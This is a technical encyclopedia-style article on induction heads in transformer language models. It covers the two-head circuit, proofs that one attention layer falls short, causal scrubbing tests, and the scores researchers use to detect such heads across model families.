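# Induction heads across model families, sizes and architectures

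## What induction heads are and what it means for them to recur

An induction head is a component of a language model that helps the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If B came right after A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability that the model gives to B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) coined the name in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by analogy with inductive reasoning, because what followed A once will probably follow it again. Researchers have since reported induction heads in models that differ in size, maker and design. That has made them a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained neural networks carry out, and a test case for whether different networks develop the same internal parts.

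In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the short stretch of training in which its induction heads formed. The paragraph mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before introducing a new character, Mrs Potter. The later version of the model was clearly worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", presumably because it now leaned towards "Dursley". It did much better on the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that the paragraph repeats several times. Olsson and colleagues point out that one paragraph is only an anecdote. Still, the mistake is more informative than the success, because a model that had merely got better at English would have no reason to get worse at "Mrs Potter".

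### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and zero if it was one. Anthropic's 2022 research models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would have produced a loss of about 11.1 nats per token.

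Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its result to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward (MLP) layers process each position separately, and only the attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Anthropic's smaller models have twelve per layer.

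From the residual-stream vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It does this by multiplying with three matrices that training has set. The rest is two lines of arithmetic:

```
A(i, j)   = softmax over j ≤ i of ( q_i · k_j / √d )
output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) v_j
```

Here i is the current position, j runs over that position and all earlier ones, d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current query. It takes a weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two lines are separable. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while values and W_O determine what it brings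 back and how that shifts the prediction. An induction head needs particular settings of both.

Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with attention-only transformers. These models have no MLP layers, so researchers can read their computation fairly directly from the weights. They found induction heads in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer models.

### The definition

Reading weights gets much harder once a model has MLP layers, and practically every model in use has them. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on one artificial test. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and record each head's activity during the second showing. If the sequence contains token 402 followed by token 91, an induction head attends to the 91 in the first copy when the model reaches 402 for the second time. Attending to the token that followed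 an earlier copy of the current token is called prefix matching. The head also raises the probability of 91 as the next token, which is called copying. A head that scores well above chance on both is an induction head.

The tokens are random because results on ordinary text would have too many other possible explanations. A model may have seen "Mrs Dursley" thousands of times in training and memorised the pair. It can hardly have memorised that token 91 follows token 402, since a vocabulary of 65,536 allows more than four billion ordered pairs and uniform sampling makes them all equally likely. Random tokens also rule out a cruder kind of head, which attends to any earlier token that would plausibly fit next, regardless of what came before it. On English prose, such a head could easily be mistaken for an induction head. Elhage and colleagues, who used random sequences repeated three times,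 thought this was probably the hardest test possible.

Heads might act differently on real input than on the random tokens used to test them. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that prefix-matching scores across the heads of a speech model had a similar distribution on random and well-formed sequences. This is reassuring about the attention half of the definition, which these scores measure.

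The copying half of the definition is applied loosely. Heads show both properties by degrees, and any cut-off is a choice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a head if it gives the right token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one head that copied repeated text literally and scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helped with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They counted both as induction heads. Much later work measures only prefix matching and uses it as a proxy for both properties, which the speech study acknowledges is a shortcut. This shortcut can give worse results. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which attempted to trace which training examples promote induction heads, a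 probe built on the attention half alone did worse than a probe of the full head.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or heads that do a fuzzier version of the same thing, account for most in-context learning in large transformers. People use the term "in-context learning" in two ways.

One sense of in-context learning is the fall in loss along a text. Tokens late in a document are easier to predict than early ones because the model has already seen the document's language, subject and names. Olsson and colleagues measure this with an in-context learning score, the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. In their models with more than one layer, the score settled at roughly 0.4 nats, so the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability (as a geometric mean) at the later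 position as at the earlier one.

The other meaning is few-shot learning, which became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3 and is what most people now have in mind. A user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one.

Olsson and colleagues chose the falling loss because it is more general and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate any specific ability. Their results show how much the two meanings can differ. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters get about the same score, but hardly anyone would expect them to be equally good at picking up a task from examples. So an experiment that links induction heads to the score does not by itself link them to few-shot learning.

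### The models

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of model families.

Anthropic's 2022 research models are the 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained or borrowed for their study. Twelve are small, with one to six layers, and half of them are attention-only. Six are larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest are variants of the small ones with different training text or a modified attention mechanism.

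In a comment published with the Anthropic paper, Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of open-weight models, and to the similar GPT-Neo. He identified head 20 of layer 21 in the largest GPT-2 as a likely induction head.

EleutherAI, a research group, built the Pythia model family for studying training. For each model size, EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, starting with the random initial weights.

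OLMo and OLMoE, both from the Allen Institute for AI, also come with public checkpoints. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about one billion of its seven billion weights on each token.

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of sequence model that carries a fixed-size state forward from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. It has no attention heads, so it cannot have induction heads under the definition above, though it may well copy earlier tokens.

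Public checkpoints matter because a finished model doesn't show when its parts formed, and few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model to find out. The checkpoints also have to start early enough, since induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in Anthropic's models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the checkpoints of three models with roughly a billion active parameters each. Xu notes that OLMo's first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens and OLMoE's is at 20 billion. Xu reports that OLMoE's induction heads are present at 20 billion tokens, but they could have formed far earlier, because no earlier checkpoint is public.

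### Four things that could recur

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they carry out a computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality for vision networks as a deliberately speculative claim, and noted that one of cell theory's founding claims had turned out to be badly wrong.

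Researchers have since become somewhat less cautious. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data will naturally form similar circuits, a fundamental premise of the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They separate a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and find much better support for the weak form.

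For induction heads a finer division is useful, because "the same thing turns up in another model" can mean any of these:

- the behaviour: after A B … A, the model as a whole makes B more likely;
- the attention pattern: some head in the model attends to the token that followed the earlier A;
- the wiring: the same kinds of earlier components supply that head with what it needs to find the token;
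- the role: the model depends on such heads to the same extent and for the same things.

The behaviour is the easiest to establish, because it needs only the model's outputs, but it shows the least about the mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that two systems can perform equally well by completely different means, so finding the mechanism requires intervening inside the model. For example, *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models with a dedicated copying component added to an ordinary transformer. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15, yet the models with the copying component copied better overall.

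The same attention pattern can recur in another model but be produced by a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some of GPT-2's induction heads depend on a different arrangement of earlier heads. This arrangement uses position information that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream and Anthropic's models do not. Lieberum's test cannot distinguish the two arrangements and was not designed to.

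The usual way to test a head's role is ablation, which means removing a component's output and measuring what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues compare it to knocking out a gene. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing three heads from the one-billion-parameter OLMo reduced its accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 1.00% to 0.05%, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers raised it to 2.20%. The drop is in the expected direction, but accuracy was very low to begin with. If the test used 2,000 sequences, the batch size Xu gives for the same recipe, the model went from twenty correct answers to one.

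Removing heads one at a time can mislead in the other direction. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a model that loses its strongest induction head may lose almost no accuracy, because weaker ones take over immediately. Two models could therefore show the same attention pattern in the same number of heads and still differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when any one of those heads is removed. The set of induction heads can also change during training. In Xu's three models, the set at the time of formation overlapped with the set at the end of training by only about a third.

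## How two attention heads complete a repeated pair

Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer attention-only transformer completes a repeated pair by studying its weights, and found that the task takes two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. An induction head in the second layer attends to the position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

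### Finding the right position

Elhage and colleagues write an attention head in a more compact notation than the one used so far:

```
A    = softmax( xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x )
h(x) = ( A ⊗ W_O W_V ) x
```

Here x holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions, and h(x) is what the head adds to them. W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The symbol ⊗ means that A mixes positions, while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position in the same way. The formula leaves out the constant √d, which only rescales the scores. The product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head reads, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it writes.

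In the first layer, x contains only token embeddings, the vectors that a matrix W_E assigns to tokens. A first-layer head therefore also needs position information to attend to the preceding token regardless of what that token is. Elhage and colleagues' models add a wave-like (sinusoidal) position signal to the input of W_Q and W_K. Moving one place along in this signal is a fixed rotation, so W_QK can learn the rotation for "one place back". The previous-token head in their two-layer model attended mostly to the preceding token, but also a little to the current token and the one two places back.

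The head's W_OV then copies the preceding token into the current position. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained similar models in which the copy went into a separate subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream apart from those that hold the position's own token. Each position then holds both its own token and the preceding one.

The keys of the induction head read the second label. This is K-composition, and it gives the following score between the current position i and an earlier position j:

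```
score(i, j) ≈ t_iᵀ M t_(j−1)

M = W_Eᵀ · W_QK(induction head) · W_OV(previous-token head) · W_E
```

The vector t_i has a 1 in the slot for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its diagonal entries score each token against itself. If the diagonal entries are large and the others are small, the head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current token. This part of the score does not depend on the token at position j itself. Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ A(prev) ⊗ W, where Id means that the query information has stayed at its position and A(prev) means that the key information has moved forward by one position.

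A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits measured which second-layer heads read from which first-layer heads by comparing the size of the product W_QK W_OV with the sizes of the two matrices taken separately, then subtracting the value that random matrices would give. The published diagram showed only one significant connection, from the previous-token head into the keys of the induction heads. It looked this simple partly because a software bug multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, and the resulting number happened to respond strongly to the composition that induction heads need and filter out other kinds. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

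### Four positions worked through

Suppose the text so far is 402, 91, 7, 402, and the model has to predict the fifth token. Suppose also that the induction head gives a score of 4 to each position whose preceding token matches the current token, and 0 to every other position.

| Position | Token | Preceding token | Score against the current 402 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | none | 0 | 1.7% |
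| 2 | 91 | 402 | 4 | 94.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 91 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 402 | 7 | 0 | 1.7% |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. That gives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) = 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95%, for position 2. Position 1 also holds a 402, but it gets no extra attention because its score depends on the token before it.

Suppose next that the head adds 3 to the logit of any token that it gives all its attention. A logit is a token's raw score before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The head then adds about 2.8 to the logit of 91, which multiplies by about 17 the odds of 91 against a token that has not appeared in the text.

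A score of 4 is enough only because the text is so short. With 499 competing positions instead of 3, all at a score of 0, the same match would get about 10% of the attention, and the head would need a score of about 9 to get back to 95%. Trained heads must also attend somewhere when nothing matches. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied then attend to a special token at the start of the text, where the value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. For this reason they plot attention weighted by the size of the value vector, which makes attention to that token look faint.

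### Testing for copying

Once the head attends to position 2, its effect on the logits depends on the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U (the unembedding) turns a residual-stream vector into logits. Each entry gives how much attending to one input token changes the logit of one output token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would indicate whether a head copies.

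Eigenvalues can be used to test whether a head copies the tokens it attends to. The relevant matrix maps each attended token to its effect on the output logits. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which might be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as one word with and without a capital letter. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, while a matrix that copies every token onto itself has only positive ones. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is therefore 1 for a head whose eigenvalues are all positive and near 0 for a random one.

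The test can be wrong about individual tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this matrix:

```
 −1   3
 −2   4
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the top score of 1. But its upper left entry is negative, so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and describe a positive result as copying "on average". They kept the test because it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

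High copying scores are also common among heads that do no induction. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied by this measure. Induction heads differ in that they also score high on the eigenvalue test for the matching matrix M. When Elhage and colleagues tested both matrices in their two-layer model, every induction head scored near the top on both. They worry that this result is circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong K-composition alone would not make the eigenvalues positive, and matching a token with itself requires positive eigenvalues.

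Olsson and colleagues later checked their behavioural definition against the weights of small attention-only models. A head's copying score on repeated random tokens tracked its eigenvalue ratio, and its prefix-matching score tracked the sum of the eigenvalues of the previous-token term. The behavioural test therefore reliably identifies the K-composition circuit in the models whose weights the researchers could read.

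### Why one attention layer falls short

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has written anything into the keys, so the key at a position depends only on the token there and perhaps on the position. Token 91 therefore has the same key whether token 402 or some other token came before it.

The text 402, 91, 7, 402 should continue with 91, and 402, 7, 91, 402 should continue with 7. A single attention layer without position information makes the same prediction for both, because they contain the same tokens and end in the same one. With position information, a head that favoured tokens two places back would get both right, but only because of how far apart the two 402s happen to be. It would fail if another token were added between them.

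According to Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer attention-only model can learn a large set of "skip-trigrams", which are rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that token is the current one, make a third token more likely". Because one matrix determines the source token and another determines the output, the rules interfere with each other. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

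Some skip-trigrams resemble induction. The tokeniser that Elhage and colleagues used often treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only for names that appeared in the training data.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. An explicit construction from 2023 shows that two layers with one head each are enough. In the same work, one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task under one way of generating the data, while two-layer transformers learned it. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer fails on texts of length N if its size is fixed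 or grows more slowly than N.

Both results rest on communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange when each holds part of a problem. Roughly, the answer depends on which tokens stood next to each other, but a single layer can only add up contributions that each come from one position. It would have to carry enough of the text to the last position to reconstruct the neighbours there. The theorems therefore do not rule out a one-layer model that grows with the length of its texts, but adding a second layer needs fewer weights.

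Adding heads to the single layer does not remove the difficulty for longer chains. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky defined a task in which the model must apply induction several times in a row. One step is

```
find(i) = the position just after the most recent earlier copy of the token at i
          (0 if there is none)
```

and a two-hop task applies find twice. In the text B, C, A, B, A, the first hop goes from the final A to the B that followed the earlier A. The second hop goes from that B to the C that followed the earlier B, so the answer is C. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) contains a proof that a one-layer attention-only transformer with k heads cannot solve the task with k + 1 hops. The proof works by translation. It encodes a string of k + 1 bits as an induction text in which each token depends on at most one bit, so that solving the text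 would reveal whether the number of ones is odd or even. Other results in the paper rule out computing that with only k heads.

All of this concerns standard attention. Olsson and colleagues also built a "smeared key" variant that blends each key with the one before it, so a single layer gets some of the information a previous-token head would otherwise supply. This variant matters for the timing of the phase change.

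### Testing the two-head account

If the account is right, replacing each head's attention with the pattern the account predicts should raise the loss only slightly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this on two-layer attention-only transformers and reported the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He measured how much the loss rose when he removed a head, then how much of that rise he could undo by giving the head an idealised attention pattern.

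For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered a further 10%. These patterns don't explain the remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution.

Redwood's post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies a harder test. In causal scrubbing, the researcher takes the parts of the model that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and runs them on unrelated text. If they are irrelevant, the loss should stay the same. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each, and the researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction is especially useful. The loss was 0.160 nats normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads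 ran on unrelated text. The table gives the share of this 0.053 gap that each hypothesis recovered.

| What the induction heads may read | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account: current token (queries, values), previous-token head (keys) | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads on the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
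| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The standard account did worst on the queries, surprisingly, since the query is supposed to be just the current token. The researchers attribute this to several first-layer heads that attend from a token to itself or to earlier copies of it. These heads change the vector at that position in a predictable way, and the induction heads' weights have adapted to the change. The extra gain from the last three tokens fits Scherlis's finding about longer matches.

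The four heads in the last row are the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe, which the tokeniser splits into two tokens. It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an". The final version of the hypothesis treated the three copy-seeking heads as if they always attended to the current token, and separated typical from atypical positions for the previous-token head. It recovered 89%, compared with 91% for a less specific version.

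The 65% and 35% figures don't necessarily conflict. Scherlis gave the induction head a finished attention pattern, while the scrubbing experiment made the head compute its pattern from only the inputs that the account allows. The two experiments also measured the loss on different selections of text. The results suggest that the account describes where the head attends better than how it computes its attention pattern. When the researchers asked some of the people behind the Anthropic paper to guess the result in advance, the guesses were roughly right, so the account's incompleteness was not a surprise. The incompleteness does affect what it can mean to say that another model has "the same circuit", since the two-head circuit simplifies even the small transformers from which researchers derived it.

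### GPT-2's pointer arithmetic

The position vectors that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream open a second route to the same behaviour, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. In the text 402, 91, 7, 402 it would go as follows:

1. An earlier head attends from position 4 to position 1, because both hold 402.
2. Its W_OV copies the position vector for "1" into position 4.
3. The induction head's W_Q reads that vector and rotates it one place forward, so that the query matches "2".
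4. The key at position 2 contains the position vector for "2", so the head attends there and copies 91.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the query. This route doesn't use the previous-token head, and the key at position 2 doesn't depend on the token before it. Removing the previous-token heads could distinguish the two routes, since it should disable the K-composition circuit and leave pointer arithmetic intact.

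Olsson and colleagues give no measurements with their description, so it remains unclear how many of GPT-2's induction heads use this route and whether some use both.

Models that keep position out of the residual stream cannot do step 2. In Anthropic's models, the position signal enters each head just before W_Q and W_K. A head can use it to choose where to attend, but W_V never receives it, so no head can copy one token's position to another token. The same limit applies to the now common rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Elhage and colleagues point out that these also put no position information into the residual stream. Rotary models can still use the K-composition circuit, because a previous-token head can find the preceding position from the rotation alone.

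This argument rules out some ways a rotary model could form induction heads, but it does not establish which one the model uses. Later layers could compute something like a position themselves and write it into the residual stream. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that K-composition with a previous-token head was the basic building block of induction heads in large models too. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues, who included many of the same researchers, called their evidence on the mechanism in large models much weaker because those models have MLP layers.

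### Short and long prefixes

Heads on the K-composition route can also differ in how much of the earlier text has to match. The simplest kind matches one token, so after A it attends to a token that followed any earlier A. A stricter kind matches two, so after X A it attends only to a token that followed an earlier X A. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention term that would do this. One earlier head moves information about the preceding token into the query, another moves information from two positions earlier into the key, and the induction head compares the two.

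Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found both kinds in the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2. They wanted to know why models have so many induction heads that seem redundant. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's output into many directions, ideally each with one recognisable meaning. The directions belonging to head 5.1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero) responded mostly to repeats of two or more tokens, which suggested that the head specialises.

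They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. On random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the correct position was below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5's average was already about 0.7 with one matching token. In a second test, they took real text with a repeat of the form A B C … A B and replaced the first A with a random token, leaving only B to match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

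The usual test, a random sequence shown twice, doesn't reveal this difference. From the second token of the repeat onwards, at least two tokens always match, so both heads score well. The choice of test could therefore decide whether head 5.1 counts as an induction head. With the cut-off of 0.3 in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, it would count when tested on a repeated sequence but not on isolated pairs.

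Induction heads do not always specialise in this way. Kissane and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on a two-layer attention-only model, in which both induction heads matched longer prefixes. A larger model may have enough heads to divide the work, but two models are weak evidence for that. They also leave open how GPT-2 Small computes either attention pattern, so their result shows that the heads depend on different information in the text but reveals little about which earlier heads supply it.

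### Choosing among several earlier copies

In real text the current token may have occurred many times, with different successors, and the basic circuit has no rule for choosing among them. In the text 402, 91, 402, 7, 402, positions 2 and 4 both follow a 402. If each scores 4 and the rest score 0, each gets about 49% of the attention, and the head promotes 91 and 7 equally. If the head also had a preference for recent positions that added 2 to the later match's score, position 4 would get about 88%. The formal task defined by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky always uses the most recent earlier occurrence.

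When a sequence has appeared several times, trained induction heads differ in which earlier copies they attend to, even within one layer. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with about 1.5 billion parameters, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times, and examined the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mainly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 spread its attention about evenly over all of them. Head 7 did much the same, but also attended to the tokens around each match. All four heads would pass a test that shows a sequence only twice, because there is only one earlier copy to attend to.

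When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order in the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. The heads may be matching prefixes of two or three tokens, which scrambling would mostly break up even though it keeps the same tokens.

Saanum and Schulz also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in random order. Most of the heads attended more strongly to the version that matched the current one. Head 7 at first attended evenly across the versions and concentrated on the matching one only after the third phrase. Saanum and Schulz take this as a sign of learning within the text, perhaps driven by something like a prediction error. They may be right, but the order of presentation matters. In their example order, which begins A, B, A, C, the third phrase already has an earlier match, and evenly spread attention at that point would be hard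 to explain by a fixed rule. If the sequence had begun A, B, C, no phrase could have had a match before the fourth, and a head with a fixed rule favoring longer prefixes would have produced the same pattern. They report attention patterns but no ablations or analysis of the weights, so their evidence cannot show which earlier heads make the difference.

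## How induction heads are detected and which models have them

Researchers say a model "has induction heads" when at least one of its heads passes a particular cut-off on a particular score. They use several scores, and the number of heads they report depends heavily on which one they choose.

### Prefix matching

The prefix-matching score is the most common measure. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives it as a formula. The input is a start marker at position 0, then N = 50 random tokens at positions 1 to 50, then the same 50 tokens at positions 51 to 100:

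```
PM = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A(t, t − N + 1)      for t = N + 1 … 2N − 1
```

A(t, j) is the head's attention from position t to position j. The first random token appears at position 1 and again at position 51. At position 51, the token to copy is therefore at position 2, 49 positions back. The distance is the same for every later token, and the score is the average of 49 attention weights. The speech study then averaged the score over 40 sequences, and Olsson and colleagues averaged it over 10.

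A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 on average, because it gives the right token 1/52 of its attention at position 51, where it can choose among 52 positions, and 1/100 at position 99. A score of 0.3 is therefore about 22 times what even attention would produce. This baseline falls as the sequence gets longer, and with 500 random tokens instead of 50 it would be about 0.0014.

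The score can be wrong in both directions. A head that always attended 49 positions back, regardless of the tokens, would get a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely at that distance, but *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for Penzai, a software library for inspecting neural networks, shows a head in Google's Gemma 7B that seems to attend two tokens back regardless of content. On a three-token sequence shown twice, that head would look like an induction head. Running the test at two different lengths would show that it isn't one.

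The start marker also affects scores, because many heads attend to it when there is nothing to copy. Anthropic's researchers found that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text scored anomalously low on the test sequences. They mistakenly left it out of their copying test.

Tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary can also confuse a model. According to the tutorial, this tends to happen with Gemma 7B, so the tutorial uses 20 random digits shown twice. With only ten digits, about 19 pairs of equal digits should occur by chance within the first showing. The candidate heads attended, somewhat weakly, to the tokens that followed these accidental repeats. In the second showing, most of them started one or two tokens late. The tutorial suggests that the model suppresses its induction heads after misleading repeats until there is evidence of real copying. A simpler possibility is that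 these heads match prefixes of two or three tokens and cannot start until the whole prefix has repeated. Either way, the late start lowers their average.

Ordinary text avoids strange inputs but gives up the control that random tokens provide. Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used ordinary text in *HeadVis* (2026), which describes a tool for browsing attention heads. Their induction score is a head's average attention, over a standard text dataset, from the second A to the B that followed the first A. They point out that it counts only literal matches. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The induction score doesn't count this because "gleam" had not appeared before. When they broke the attention score into its contributions, they found that the head was matching the vowel sound at the end of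 the line. It then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. They found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle".

### Copying

A head can attend to the right token without making it more likely, so researchers usually check the head's effect with logit attribution. The head's output from position j is W_O · A(t, j) · v_j, and multiplying it by the unembedding W_U gives its direct contribution to each token's logit. The copying score is based on the contribution to the attended token's logit, minus the average over the vocabulary. Researchers subtract the average because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

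*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a variant to check whether the "opinion heads" it studies are induction heads. It compares a head's contribution to the correct token with its contributions to 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. This makes heads with large and small outputs comparable, but a head with hardly any influence on the prediction can score as high as one that dominates it.

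The study counts a head as an induction head if it scores above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of the 1,024 heads passed, and none of them was among the ten strongest opinion heads. By construction, about 51 heads are above each cut-off, so two or three would pass both by chance if the scores were unrelated. Seven is more than that, so the two properties tend to go together, but the rule would probably return a few heads even in a model with no induction heads.

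*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads. It cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. Copying would then be a poor way to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

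The copying score is not enough on its own, but it is still useful alongside prefix matching, which also picks out heads that do the opposite of copying. Anthropic's models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that match prefixes well but score negative on copying, which means these heads make the attended token less likely. A search based only on attention would count them as induction heads.

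Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it misses effects that pass through later layers. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers further process the output of their translation head, which would explain its low copying score. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models produce the answer to an arithmetic problem, multiplies the prefix-matching and copying scores. By that rule, the translation head would score 0.17 and Olsson and colleagues' literal copying head 0.67, if the two studies measured copying on the same scale.

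### Selectivity ratios and the cut-off

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains one random pair A B surrounded by filler, and a second A at the end. The selectivity ratio compares the head's attention to B with a baseline for the other positions:

```
selectivity = (attention to the target) / ( 1 / (T − k) )
```

T is the number of tokens, here 256, and k is the number of target positions, here 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly gets a ratio of about 1. Under the printed formula, the ratio cannot exceed 255, because attention cannot exceed 1, but the preprint reports 681 for an induction head and about 98 million for a previous-token head. Presumably Xu's code divides by the attention the head actually gives to other positions, which can be close to zero. Xu's usual cut-off of 50 corresponds to about 0.20 of a head's attention under the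 printed formula, or about 0.16 if the code does divide this way. Both are looser than the cut-off of 0.3 in *Copy-Paste Language Models*.

To find out what ratios arise by chance, Xu also computed the ratio for randomly chosen target positions, 500 times for each model. The 99th percentile of these chance ratios was below 2 in all five models checked. About 33 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, 12 of the 256 in OLMo 1B and 70 of the 256 in OLMoE are above their model's 99th percentile. With the cut-off of 50, the counts are 3, 3 and 4. A head with a ratio slightly above chance attends to the right token only a little more than to others, so the larger counts probably include many heads that mostly do something else.

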